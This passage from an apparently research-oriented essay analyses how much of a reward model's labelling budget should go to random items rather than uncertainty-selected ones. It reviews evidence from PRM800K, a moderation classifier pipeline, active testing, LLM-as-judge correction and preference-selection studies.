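Rewarding changes in a model's predictions may also be the wrong aim, because a noisy label can change them greatly without making them more accurate. In the high-dimensional example, a classifier that relies on noise may change its predictions considerably after each uncertain label while learning little about the useful feature.

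### Evidence from newer models

All of these experiments date from 2023 or earlier, before current language models. Kazerouni and colleagues used networks with two hidden layers of 20 or 50 units, and Ayed and Hayou's larger ResNet has about 20 million parameters. Țifrea and colleagues also trained a ResNet, which was pretrained on a large collection of other images. With up to 1,100 labels on five image data sets, uncertainty sampling did worse than random sampling at many budgets. They did not test mixtures in these image experiments, and they leave open whether the explanation for linear models applies to the ResNet.

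In *Are Candidate Models Really Needed for Active Learning?*, Mohan, Manjunath and colleagues (2026) combined random images with those on which the network was least confident. The results varied by type of network. By the last round of the comparison, the researchers had labelled all or nearly all of the 50,000 training images, so the final accuracies are of little use for judging which images are worth choosing.

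There appear to be no experiments that vary the random share for large language models. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent advantage for an uncertainty-based method over random sampling on preference data, but it tested no mixtures. *Rethinking Data Selection* (Pandia, Misra and Ettinger, 2026) also compared pure strategies and investigated why random selection did so well.

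One study fine-tuned two open models, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, on three sets of multiple-choice questions. It selected between 1% and 75% of the training items, either at random or by one of five difficulty scores. The scores included the model's average confidence in the correct answer and how much that confidence varied during training. Unlike uncertainty sampling, both require the correct answers in advance. The best score depended on the data set, and random selection was consistently competitive and often the best.

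To measure coverage, the researchers clustered the training items by the model's internal representations and compared how the selected items and the full data were spread across the clusters. Random selection always gave the closest match. Accuracy tended to be lower when the match was worse, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90.

The team then built a selection method that ignores difficulty and takes one item from each cluster. It did about as well as random selection on the three question sets, and occasionally better. On Tülu 3, a much more varied collection of training data, it did better than every other method when only a small fraction was selected, probably because a random sample of that size can miss small groups of items.

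These results suggest that difficulty scores fail because they leave out regions of the data. But the scores with the poorest coverage may also choose the least useful items, which could explain the correlation instead. Increasing the share of random items in steps would help to separate the two explanations. If poor coverage is the main problem, a small random share should recover most of the lost accuracy, and further increases should add little. If the difficult items are themselves poor training data, accuracy should keep rising until all the items are random.

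## What can the random items measure that the uncertain ones cannot?

Attenberg and Provost (2011) argue in *Inactive Learning?* that developers can't tell whether uncertainty sampling is working from the data an active learner has selected, and they count this among the difficulties of using active learning in practice. Researchers can repeat a labelling experiment many times and score each run on thousands of spare labels, but a developer labels once and has only those labels to judge from.

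In *Online Choice of Active Learning Algorithms*, Baram, El Yaniv and Luz (2004) named reliable estimates of progress as a major challenge for a program that switches between selection rules during labelling. Instead of using test labels, they score a classifier by how evenly it divides the pool between the classes. A classifier that is confidently wrong about a whole region can still score well. Random items avoid this problem because they are a fair sample of the pool, so the model's error rate on them estimates its error rate on the whole pool.

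Testing a model on uncertain items usually overstates its error. Suppose a model is unsure about 5% of the pool and gets 45% of those items wrong, but only 2% of the rest. Its error on the pool is 4.2%, while a test on the uncertain items gives 45%. If its error on the rest triples to 6%, the pool error nearly doubles to 8%, but the test still gives 45%. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) adds that the overstatement is greater for overconfident models, which makes it unsafe to compare models this way. Such a test can also understate the error. In the four-group example, the final threshold classified every labelled point correctly and still had a 5% error on the pool.

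### How much a few hundred labels can show

If a model's accuracy is a, the 95% interval from m random labels is about ±1.96√(a(1 − a)/m). The last column of the table covers the case where none of the m items is a confident error. Such errors could still make up about 3/m of the pool, by the 3/β rule for reaching a small region.

| Random labels | Interval when accuracy is near 75% | Confident errors still possible if none appear |
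|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±12 points | 5.8% of the pool |
| 100 | ±8.5 points | 3.0% |
| 200 | ±6.0 points | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | ±2.7 points | 0.3% |

If 200 random labels reveal no confident errors, a pool of 100,000 could still contain 1,500 of them, or 1.5%. If the model is sure about only 80 of the 200 items, up to 3.7% of its sure predictions could be wrong. To lower that limit to 1.5%, the developer needs 200 random items on which the model is sure.

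### Checking the uncertainty scores

The checks below require recording the model's prediction and confidence for each random item before the model trains on it. The developer can then group the items by confidence and compare the number of errors in each group with the number that the model's probabilities imply. Here is an invented example for a reward model that agrees with people on 150 of 200 random comparisons.

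| Model's confidence | Items | Errors implied by the model's probabilities | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% (average 60%) | 60 | 24 | 25 |
| 70–90% (average 80%) | 60 | 12 | 13 |
| Over 90% (average 96%) | 80 | 3 | 12 |

Errors become more common as confidence falls, from 15% in the bottom row to 42% in the top one, so uncertainty sampling is better than chance at finding them. But the bottom row has about four times as many errors as the model's probabilities imply. With only 80 items, the true rate there could be anywhere from 9% to 24%, though even 9% is more than double the implied rate.

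The next step is to have other people relabel those 12 items, because some of the apparent errors will be the labeller's. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, found an extreme case in a standard set of film-review sentences. Of the 45 sentences whose recorded label a large language model had given a probability below 0.7%, 75% were mislabelled. Getting two extra opinions on each of the 12 items takes 24 labels, which is little work compared with chasing errors that don't exist.

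Then the developer should check whether the remaining errors have something in common. Suppose nine remain and seven of them are on medical questions, which make up a quarter of the sure predictions. That would happen by chance about once in 750 times, so it is worth labelling more medical comparisons on purpose. This figure applies only if the developer chose the grouping in advance, because someone who tries fifty groupings will probably find a coincidence or two. Errors with nothing in common are harder to act on, since there is no particular kind of comparison to label more of.

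A third check is whether the uncertain labels are any good as training data. The developer trains one model on random labels and another on the same number of uncertain ones, then tests both on random items that neither has seen. With 200 random items split into five groups of 40, each random-label model trains on 160 and both models are tested on the other 40, and this is repeated until every group has been used for testing. If exactly one of the two models is right on 40 of the 200 items, the difference in accuracy has an interval of about ±6 points. This can reveal a failure like the one in the high-dimensional experiments. It can't confirm the usual benefit, which was under three points in the benchmark by Lu and colleagues, because an interval of ±3 points takes about 850 test items. Uncertainty sampling also often overtakes random sampling later, so a comparison at 160 labels doesn't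 show which would be better at 2,000.

Repeating these measurements each round can detect drift, but ten random items a round give an interval of ±27 points, so the rounds have to be pooled. If accuracy on the latest 50 random items is up to 14 points lower than on the previous 150, the fall could be chance. After a larger fall, running an old copy of the model on the new items helps explain it. If the old copy also does worse than it used to, the data have changed. If only the current model does worse, the latest training is the more likely cause.

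### Training and testing on the same items

Once a model has trained on an item, its prediction for that item says little about how it will do on new ones. There are three common ways around this:

- **Hold out a part.** The developer keeps, say, 100 of the 200 random items away from both training and selection. The test is clean, but only half of the random labels are left to find neglected regions, and the interval widens to ±8.5 points.
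- **Cross-validate.** The developer trains several models, each on all the uncertain labels and most of the random ones, and tests each on the random items it missed. All 200 items serve both purposes, at the price of extra training runs.
- **Test, then train.** The current model predicts each new batch of random items before their labels join the training set. Nothing is wasted, but the early scores describe earlier and usually weaker models.

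Cross-validation is often the best choice for ordinary random data, but here it hides the errors that the random items are meant to find. For example, a model might be confidently wrong in 100 small pockets, each holding 0.1% of the pool. One random label in a pocket would lead uncertainty sampling to label its neighbours, which would correct the pocket.

| Method | Pool error left in the pockets | Average estimate of it |
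|---|---|---|
| Hold out 100, use the other 100 | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| Cross-validate all 200 | 8.2% | 0% |
| Test each batch, then train | 8.2% | 9.1% |

The 200 random items fall in about 18 of the pockets. When cross-validation leaves one of those items out, its neighbours' labels stay in the training set, so the model gets it right. The other 82 pockets contribute no test items. Testing the model on each batch before training on it counts the error when it first appears. This overestimates the error only because the model improves later.

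Testing before training is therefore the better default for tracking a project from round to round. Holding out a part is worthwhile when a decision, such as whether to train a chatbot against the reward model, depends on the final number. The held-out part remains an unbiased test only if nobody uses it repeatedly to choose between models or settings.

### Choosing test items by their expected error

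Active testing, the method of Kossen and colleagues, can give an unbiased estimate of the loss without uniform sampling. It samples test items more often when the model is likely to do badly on them, and corrects for this with importance weights. If an item has loss ℓ and a chance q of selection on a draw, then ℓ/q estimates the total loss on the pool. If q were exactly proportional to ℓ, this ratio would be the same for every item, and a single label would give the exact total.

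The losses are unknown beforehand, so a second model, called a surrogate, predicts which label a person would give. An item is more likely to be selected when the surrogate's prediction suggests that the tested model is wrong about it. The weights are those Farquhar and colleagues derived for items that leave the pool.

Kossen and colleagues evaluated image classifiers trained on 50,000 pictures, using groups of similar networks as surrogates. They needed about a quarter as many test labels as random sampling on the simpler data sets, and about half as many on one with 100 classes.

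The surrogate has to differ from the model under test. When the researchers used a network's own entropy instead, on clothing images with only 250 training pictures, the estimates were worse than those from random sampling. In another test, entropy understated the loss on some confident mistakes by orders of magnitude, so those items had almost no chance of selection. A group of separately trained networks identified most of them. The researchers also never let an item's chance fall below 0.2 times its chance under uniform sampling. A random share of λ = 0.2 gives the same minimum.

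Favoring uncertain items moderately can give a more precise estimate than favoring them strongly. Suppose a surrogate correctly identifies a tenth of the pool where the model errs 40% of the time, against 1.1% elsewhere, for an overall error of 5%. Sampling in proportion to the square root of the chance of error gives the most precise estimate. It sends 40% of the labels to that tenth and needs about half as many labels as random sampling for the same precision. Sampling in proportion to the chance itself sends 80% there and is no more precise than random sampling, because each of the few errors found elsewhere then counts 4.5 times. Kossen and colleagues use this proportional rule and still report gains, including for accuracy. However, they mostly report median estimation errors, which occasional large errors barely affect.

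Labels that suit a test may also be poor for training. A test has to include items on which people disagree, because they add a lot to a model's average loss, but a model learns little from them. Kossen and colleagues found that a popular rule for choosing training items, which avoids such noisy items, chose test items less well than plain entropy did.

Berrada and colleagues adapted active testing to language models with up to 70 billion parameters. Their surrogate is a language model with a small set of randomly chosen labelled examples in its prompt and no further training, so this method also starts with random labels. Across four text-classification tasks and budgets of up to 400 labels, it reduced squared error by a median of 32% relative to random testing. Squared error under random testing falls in inverse proportion to the number of labels, so matching that reduction would take roughly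 47% more random labels. On a harder set of multiple-choice questions, the advantage was smaller and sometimes absent.

The mislabelled film reviews caused the one clear failure. A strong surrogate gave those items very little chance of selection, so whenever one was selected, its large loss was multiplied by a large weight. A weaker surrogate did well on the same data.

Berrada and colleagues also propose judging a single run by resampling the weighted losses many times and seeing how much their average varies. Their nominal 95% intervals for the size of the error contained the true value 88% of the time. But resampling can't reveal a heavily weighted error that the original sample missed, so it is least dependable when confident errors are rare.

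Plain random items also suit a reward model that changes every round, because they test any later model equally well, provided it has not trained on them. An actively chosen test set is efficient only for models that fail on the same kinds of items as the model used to choose it.

### Adding a language model as a judge

Much recent work supplements a small number of human labels by having a language model judge every item. The judge may be biased, but human labels on random items can correct for this. Suppose a judge approves 80% of 100,000 chatbot responses. On a random sample of 200, people approve 74% and the judge approves 79%. The judge's approval rate is five points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate for all the responses is 75%. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. This simple correction needs random items because the judge's bias may be different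 on the uncertain ones.

How much this saves depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. With unlimited judgements, each human label is worth up to 1/(1 − ρ²) labels used without the judge, or about two when ρ is 0.71. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that yes-or-no verdicts can at most double the value of each human label if the judge is no more accurate at the task than the model it evaluates. In their experiments, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when the strongest models judged much weaker ones. Even a judge that agrees with people 85% of the time can be biased by up to 15 percentage points.

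Within that limit, a corrected judge can give a less variable estimate than the human labels alone, under conditions that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) identifies. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, recommends collecting more human ratings for the kinds of item where human and judge ratings are harder to match.

*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives the best version of that rule. In this version, the chance of asking a person to rate an item should rise with the square root of the judge's expected squared error, up to a threshold above which a person rates every item. If the judge is equally unreliable on all items, the rule reduces to random sampling, so selection helps only when some items are much harder to judge than others. The rule also requires knowing where the judge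 errs. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) shows that poor uncertainty scores can make the result noisier than uniform sampling would.

*Metric Match* (2026) points out that an unbiased estimate from a very small random sample can be too noisy to be informative. Its method combines a limited number of human annotations with synthetic labels from other language models, and needs 32.5% fewer human annotations to check how reliable a judge is. The synthetic labels may introduce bias, which matters most for confident errors because the other models may make the same ones.

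*Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2026) raises a different objection, that a small random set may not show which of two candidate models is better. If the models differ on only 5% of items, 200 random labels include about ten that can help to choose between them. It makes sense to make that choice by labeling the items where the models disagree, but those labels don't show how often both are wrong.

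The broadest comparison, *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025), favours random items. It tested 11 ways of predicting a model's score on a full benchmark from at most 50 of its questions, using 19 benchmarks and the complete results of earlier models. Picking questions at random and fitting a regression to the earlier models' results beat most of the methods that choose questions carefully. Its average error was 37% lower than that of simply using the model's average score on a random sample. This advantage depended on the new model resembling the earlier ones. When the new models were more accurate than all the earlier ones, none of the established methods consistently beat the simple average. One method that the team adapted from other areas of statistics did, but its gains were modest.

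## How have builders of reward models divided their labels?

Developers publish very little about how many of their labels go to random items. Researchers have described at least five labelling pipelines in detail since 2022, but none of the accounts gives the size of a random share, and only the one for OpenAI's moderation classifier includes a random stream. The best-known split is 80% to 20%, from an OpenAI study of mathematical reasoning, but the 20% were not random, so it isn't an example of λ = 0.2. Developers can keep a random share without writing about it, so the practice isn't necessarily rare.

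### Random candidates in early preference learning

Researchers have chosen comparisons by disagreement between models since the start of modern preference learning. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People compared pairs of clips, each lasting a second or two, and picked the better one. To choose the pairs, the researchers sampled many candidates, used several reward models to predict which clip a person would prefer, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. They called this a crude approximation to asking the questions whose answers would be most valuable. Choosing pairs this way made the results worse in some tasks.

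*Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) kept the method. It draws clips uniformly from the agent's recorded experience and labels the pairs with the largest variance, citing an earlier comparison by Lee and colleagues in which this rule reliably produced the best results.

The uniform draw in the first step does not create a random share, because disagreement then determines which candidates get labeled. Suppose a developer draws 1,000 random pairs and labels the 100 with the most disagreement. If all the reward models confidently agree about a pair, the developer won't label it, even when the models are all wrong. Drawing fewer candidates weakens the filter, and with only 100 candidates the developer would label them all, which is plain random sampling. To get a random share of 0.1, the developer would have to pick ten of the 100 pairs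 to label at random from the 1,000.

*S-EPOA* (2024) suggests why selecting pairs by disagreement can do harm. It argues that this method tends to select pairs with similar total rewards, in which the two clips often show nearly the same behaviour. People then find it hard to say which clip is better, so their labels are noisy. Including a small share of random pairs would reduce this problem but not remove it, as happened in the high-dimensional experiments.

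Ibarz and colleagues used recordings of human play in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). According to the survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), they first trained the agent on these recordings, then added comparisons in which the human's clip always counted as better. These comparisons need no labeller. Unlike random draws from the agent's own clips, they also add behaviour that the agent might not produce by itself. But they only cover situations that the human players reached, and they rest on the assumption that the human always played better.

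### The 80/20 split in mathematics

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest early account of active learning for a reward model. The team built PRM800K, a collection of human judgements on the steps of mathematics solutions. Its training set has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. A language model wrote all the solutions, and the team had to choose which ones people would read.

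A computer can check the final answer to each problem, so instead of using uncertainty sampling, the team looked for solutions that the current process reward model scored highly but that ended in a wrong answer. They call these convincing wrong-answer solutions. Apart from a few cases where the automatic check is mistaken, each one contains at least one step that the reward model has misjudged. The rule therefore deliberately finds confident errors, which uncertainty sampling cannot do. It relies on the automatic check, and most preference data have nothing similar because no program can check, for example, whether people would prefer one piece of advice to another.

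Human labels cost too much for the team to test this rule at full scale, so they ran a smaller experiment in which their largest reward model stood in for the labellers. They trained a small selector model on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 solutions to each problem. From these they chose N per problem to train a new reward model:

- 80% were the wrong-answer solutions with the highest scores.
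- 20% were the highest-scoring solutions that remained, whether their answers were right or wrong.

The 20% was meant to stop wrong answers from dominating the training set. It was a counterweight, a group of items that a developer adds to correct a known imbalance, whereas a random share guards against imbalances that nobody knows about. With N = 10, the counterweight is the two highest-scoring solutions among the 992 left over, so the other 990 could not be selected. If the two had been chosen at random, each of the 992 would have had about a 0.2% chance of selection.

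The difference matters for some of the selector's mistakes. Scores in the table are high or low relative to those of other solutions to the same problem.

| Selector's mistake | The 80% | The counterweight | A random 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score for a wrong answer | Targets it | May include it | Includes some |
| High score for a right answer reached by faulty reasoning | Leaves it out | May include it | Includes some |
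| Low score for a sound solution | Leaves it out | Leaves it out | Includes some |

The selector might wrongly give low scores to solutions that use an unusual but valid method of proof. Neither part of the split would then include those solutions, so labellers wouldn't see them and the error could persist. Labelling a few random solutions per problem could reveal the error if the language model uses the method often enough.

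Lightman and colleagues compared the trend lines for the two methods and estimate that their selection was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as uniform labelling. That estimate applies to the whole 80/20 mixture. They did not vary the 20% or replace it with random solutions, so the experiment doesn't show how much the 20% contributed or whether random solutions would have done better. Performance with the largest training set, which had 200 solutions per problem, fell slightly below the trend. The researchers think this is because 200 is a large share of the 1,000 available, which leaves less room for selection to help.

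The researchers also tried retraining the selector between rounds on everything labelled so far. The process was unstable for reasons they could not identify, and it produced reward models no better than those from a fixed selector. One possible cause is feedback, since each new selector learned mostly from solutions that an earlier one had rated highly. Including random solutions in each round might have made the process more stable, but nobody tested that.

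### How the contents of PRM800K changed

The real data collection had two phases. In phase 1, which supplied about 5% of the step labels, labellers judged several alternative versions of each step, and the solution continued from one they approved. In each of phase 2's ten rounds, the team generated new solutions, sent labellers the most convincing ones with wrong answers, and retrained the reward model on all the labels so far.

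| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions that end correctly | 85.1% | 13.2% | 14.2% |
| Steps that are correct | 58.6% | 74.1% | 73.1% |

Labellers steered each phase 1 solution along good steps, so this seed set was not a random sample of the language model's solutions. The steering also helps explain why so many phase 1 solutions ended correctly. The percentages in the table imply that phase 1 contributed only about 1.4% of the solutions, or roughly 1,000, because each one received many more labels than a phase 2 solution.

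The correct solutions in phase 2 were there either because the automatic check made a mistake or because the team added them by hand. Those added by hand also helped balance the selection.

In phase 2, a much smaller share of solutions reached the correct answer, but a larger share of the labelled steps were correct. Labellers stopped at the first wrong step, so a solution with nine good steps and then a mistake gave nine positive labels and one negative. This makes the bias towards wrong answers less serious for a process reward model, which learns from every labelled step.

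A skew toward wrong solutions is more serious for an outcome reward model, which learns only whether the whole solution is correct. If it were trained on PRM800K alone, about 86% of its labels would be negative. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained their outcome model on 100 uniformly sampled solutions per problem, a random share of 100%. This was practical because a computer supplied the labels.

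The PRM800K team also tried combining its selected solutions with uniformly sampled ones, but this did not improve the outcome model. The team's standard outcome model already used uniform samples, so the natural reading is that adding the selected solutions didn't help. The paper doesn't give the proportions or the scores, so the result is weak evidence for or against including a random share.

The team also selected test problems uniformly at random. It held out 500, and the process reward model picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of them. For a sample of that size, the 95% interval is about ±3.6 points. The test checks only final answers, so it could miss a tendency to approve faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer.

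The team collected 1,085,590 step labels and used about 800,000 of them for training. The rest, about 26%, were for quality control or came from tasks that a labeller could not complete. That is a larger share than many developers would consider using for random items.

### A random stream of unknown size

OpenAI's developers faced a similar problem when building their moderation classifier, which scores text but is not a reward model. Their pipeline combines random, high-score and uncertain streams, and is the only one of the five with a true random share. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* reports that the team adjusted the mixture as traffic changed and as they decided which categories most needed improvement, but it doesn't give the proportions at any stage.

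To test the pipeline, the developers started with 6,000 labelled examples from public sources and ran three rounds of selection. In each round, they scored 500,000 samples of real traffic and labelled about 2,000 of them. They also did a second run using only random sampling. About 40% of the samples selected by the mixed pipeline contained undesired content, compared with 3.4% of the random ones.

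The difference was greatest for the rarest content. Hateful text that calls for violence made up 0.67% of the mixed samples and 0.03% of the random ones. Over three rounds, the mixed pipeline would find about 40 examples, compared with about two for random sampling. The classifier also improved more with the mixed samples than with the random ones in all eight categories.

The developers did not run the pipeline without the random stream, so this experiment can't show whether that stream was worth keeping. Using only the high-score and uncertain streams would probably have found even more undesired content per label, but it might have missed some kinds entirely.

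The published figures put a rough upper limit of 62% on the random share. About 96.6% of random samples were safe, compared with 59.5% of the mixed samples, so a larger random share would have supplied more safe samples than the whole mix contained. The true share was probably well below this limit, since the other streams must have supplied some safe samples too. The final reweighting of the samples could also shift the figure.

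Besides labelling random items, the developers targeted specific confident errors. An early version of the classifier confidently labelled the bare phrase "black women" as hateful, so they wrote templates and filled them with the names of groups of people or harmless objects. This produced 69,000 artificial examples, which raised a score combining precision and recall for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. Before each release, staff also tried to provoke mistakes. They found, for example, that a "#" symbol raised the hate score, probably because many of the hateful training examples were tweets. A random sample can contain such cases, but testing a suspected weakness directly takes far fewer labels.

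They also decided against random selection when auditing the labellers' work. Nearly all random samples are safe, so a labeller who marked everything as safe would agree with the auditor almost every time. For each category, the auditors checked ten samples that labellers had marked as undesired and ten that the classifier had given a probability above 50% of being undesired. This gives a much better picture of the known problems, but it misses undesired content that both the labeller and the classifier rated as safe.

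### Labelling only uncertain solutions

A more recent pipeline for process reward models uses uncertainty sampling with no random share in its published procedure. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, built a reward model with many output layers, called heads, on top of one shared network. The model evaluates each solution up to the first step that it predicts is wrong. The solution gets a label only if, at any of those steps, the average confidence of the heads is below 95% or their predictions vary by more than a small threshold. A stronger language model, QwQ-32B, does the labelling in place of people.

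They first tested this on 100,000 solutions. With half of the labels, the reward model matched its score with all of them, 67.3% on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution. Random selection with the same number of labels scored 3.3 points lower. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds, and most beat random selection, so the gain does not depend on one particular setting.

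They then applied the method to 1,061,763 unlabelled solutions. The program kept 563,030 of them for labelling, about 53%, and the final reward model scored 75.0%. To check that selection had helped, they trained one model on 256,000 of the kept solutions and another on 256,000 drawn at random from the whole collection. The model trained on the selected solutions did consistently better. About half of the random group would also have passed the filter, so the gain came from replacing the other half with solutions on which the model's predictions were uncertain.

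This is good evidence that the skipped solutions were less useful on average, but a few of them could still have been very useful. Nearly 500,000 solutions went unlabelled because the model's predictions for them were confident. If 2% of those predictions were wrong, the pipeline missed about 10,000 confident errors. Labelling 1,000 random solutions from the skipped half would have shown how common such errors were, using less than 0.2% of the labels. QwQ-32B would still have missed some, because it makes mistakes too and scored 81.6% on the same test.

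The danger also depends on the method used to measure the reward model's uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026) notes that most studies adopt one method without systematically comparing it with others. It proposes measuring how often a model ranks two responses wrongly even though their ranges of plausible scores do not overlap. This gives a precise definition of a confident error for preference data. In its comparisons, the model's size and the network it started from mattered most. Two developers with the same selection rule could therefore leave very different numbers of confident errors unlabelled.

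### Choosing which answers to verify

Wang and colleagues, who studied the collapse of models trained on their own majority answers, also built a method for deciding which problems need a verified answer as a label. A language model writes eight solutions to each problem, and a program, rather than a trained reward model, rewards those that match the label. If a problem has no label, the program uses the majority answer instead.

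CARE uses two small classifiers to divide each batch of problems. The first predicts whether the majority answer is right, and CARE accepts that answer for the 10% or 25% of problems where it seems most likely to be right. For the rest, the second classifier estimates how much a correct label would change the training signal. CARE selects the problems with the highest estimates for labeling, up to 20% of the batch, and drops the others.

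The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests. "Ideal selection" uses the true answers to find the problems where a label would change the signal most, so no real project could use it.

| Base model | Random 20% | Most uncertain 20% | Ideal selection of 20% | CARE, 20% | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 22.9 | 22.5 | 22.8 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 32.2 | 31.5 | 35.0 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
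| Qwen3 8B | 35.5 | 36.9 | 39.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |

Uncertainty sampling did slightly worse than random selection with two of the models and slightly better with the third. CARE beat random selection by between 2.8 and 8.1 points, but better selection explains only part of that gain. In the first three columns, the model also trained on the majority answer for every unlabelled problem, even when that answer was wrong. CARE dropped most of those problems. The wrong majority answers did enough damage that even ideal selection did worse than CARE. The other methods also improved when the researchers removed the unlabelled problems from them.

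In a separate test, the researchers kept CARE's first classifier but replaced the second with random selection from the problems that the first did not classify as trustworthy. The scores fell, so the second classifier does improve on random selection.

As the paper describes it, CARE reserves no labels for randomly chosen problems. Its first classifier trains on labelled problems, but the method labels only those where the classifier rates the majority answer as unreliable. If the classifier wrongly rates a certain kind of majority answer as reliable, those problems get no labels to correct it, and the language model trains on the wrong answers. Labelling a few random problems from the group rated reliable would break this feedback loop.

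### Comparing good responses with bad ones

A developer who collects preferences has to choose both the prompts and the responses to compare. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) selects only the responses. For each prompt, 30 language models each write a response, which gives 435 possible pairs. A reward model estimates the quality of each response and its own uncertainty, a selection rule picks one pair, and another language model judges it.

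Every prompt gets a label, so no topic in the prompts is left out. Sampling bias can enter only through the choice of responses. The researchers don't describe setting aside a share of those choices for random selection, but they compare several selection rules with picking a pair at random. The table shows by how many percentage points each rule raised the average score of a chatbot trained on the labels and the accuracy of a separate reward model.

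| Pair selected | Chatbot | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Most uncertain preference (InfoMax) | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Two responses that may be the best (DTS) | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| Possible best and possible worst (DRTS) | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | +12.0 | +33.9 |

The team treats differences below 0.8 points for the chatbot and 2 points for the reward model as noise. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain pair was no better than random for the reward model and clearly worse for the chatbot. The best rules selected for a large difference in quality. Melikidze and colleagues explain that comparing a good response with a bad one gives a clearer signal than comparing two similar ones. *S-EPOA* describes a similar problem with video clips.

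These rules often pick pairs that the reward model can already rank with some confidence. The label shows when that ranking is wrong, so the rules can catch some confident errors without a random share. They are less likely to catch an excellent or terrible response that the model confidently rates as average, because such a response rarely appears to be the best or worst of the 30. DRTS draws its estimates of quality at random from the model's plausible range for each response, but this does little to raise the chance of picking a response whose range is narrow.

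Active selection reduced the number of labels needed much more for the chatbot than for the reward model. With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 labels produced a better chatbot than 60,000 labels on random pairs. The reward model needed about 40,000 labels to match training on the full set without active selection. Random pairs did well for reward models, which the researchers take as a sign that a reward model benefits more from varied data than from large gaps in quality.

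Oh and colleagues found no such gain from active selection. They trained chatbots on preferences without a separate reward model, and collected new comparisons from the chatbot throughout training. Their active method chose the prompts on which the chatbot was most uncertain, then the pairs whose scores, as implied by the chatbot's own probabilities, differed most.

In one set of tests, GPT-5-mini judged which responses were less harmful. The Qwen3 1.7B chatbot beat its starting version in 85% of comparisons after training on random pairs, and in 66% after training on actively selected pairs. Random pairs also did better by 7 points for a Llama model and 3 points for a Gemma model. With another judge, the two methods were about equal. Active selection took 20 times as long, at 181 seconds per cycle instead of 9.

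This method and DeltaUCB both favour large gaps, but their results differ, probably partly because of the range of responses. Thirty models produce some very good and some very bad answers, while responses from a single chatbot are more alike, so there is less to gain from choosing among them. The chatbot's implied scores may also be a worse guide to quality than a trained reward model's scores.

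Random selection was sometimes riskier than active selection in these experiments. When Gemma 2B trained on labels from a weak judge, its accuracy on general tests fell by an average of 12 points with random pairs and by less than half a point with active selection. The results with random pairs varied widely, which suggests that one or two of the three runs collapsed and the rest were fine. In one example of collapse, the chatbot learned to return empty responses, and the judge still chose them over the original ones more than 70% of the time.

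## How large should the random share be?

Random items have a cost whenever the developer could have used those labels better. To calculate it, let v be the relative value of an uncertain label, meaning how many random labels one uncertainty-chosen label is worth for the finished model. With a random share of λ, the average label is worth

λ + (1 − λ)v

random labels. The table shows this yield for three values of v.

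| Random share (λ) | v = 2.6 | v = 1.2 | v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.60 | 1.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 2.44 | 1.18 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 2.28 | 1.16 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 1.80 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The value v = 2.6 matches the gain that Lightman and colleagues estimated for their mathematics data. At that value, a 10% random share reduces the yield by about 6%, and a 20% share reduces it by about 12%. At v = 1.2, a 10% share reduces the yield by less than 2%. If uncertain labels are worth only half as much as random ones, random shares of 10% and 20% raise the yield from 0.5 to only 0.55 and 0.6. A small random share therefore sacrifices little yield when uncertain labels are worth more than random ones, but it gives little protection if the uncertain labels are poor throughout.

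### Reasons to mix

The yield is linear in λ, so the best share is 0 if v is above 1, and 1 if v is below 1. A developer needs some other reason to choose a share in between.

One such reason is diminishing returns. The formula gives every uncertain label the same value, but the hundredth label from a region usually adds less than the first. Suppose the benefit from each kind of label grows with the square root of the number of labels, and uncertain labels bring three times the benefit of the same number of random ones. The total benefit is then proportional to √λ + 3√(1 − λ), which is highest at λ = 0.1. If uncertain labels bring only twice the benefit, the best share is 0.2. The exact share matters little near the peak. In the first case, a share of 0.2 loses 1% of the maximum benefit, and having no random items loses 5%. The square root is only an assumption, and returns can diminish much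 faster, as in the example with ten ignored regions.

A developer who doesn't know v can also gain by testing for it. Suppose v is equally likely to be 2.6 or 0.5. Using only uncertain labels yields 1.55 on average. The developer could instead spend 10% of the budget on a test, split equally between random and uncertain labels, and spend the rest on whichever kind does better. If the test always identifies the better kind, the average yield rises to 1.75. If it is wrong more than about one time in five, the developer does better without it.

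Some developers care more about avoiding a bad result than about the average. With the same two values of v, the most cautious choice is to label only random items, which guarantees a yield of 1. A less extreme approach is to limit regret, the difference between the yield and what the better kind of label alone would have given. The regret is 1.6λ if v is 2.6, and 0.5(1 − λ) if v is 0.5. These are equal at λ = 0.24, so that share minimizes the largest possible regret. Measuring regret as a percentage of the best yield raises the share to 0.45, so this method doesn't give a single figure either.

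### Larger shares at the start

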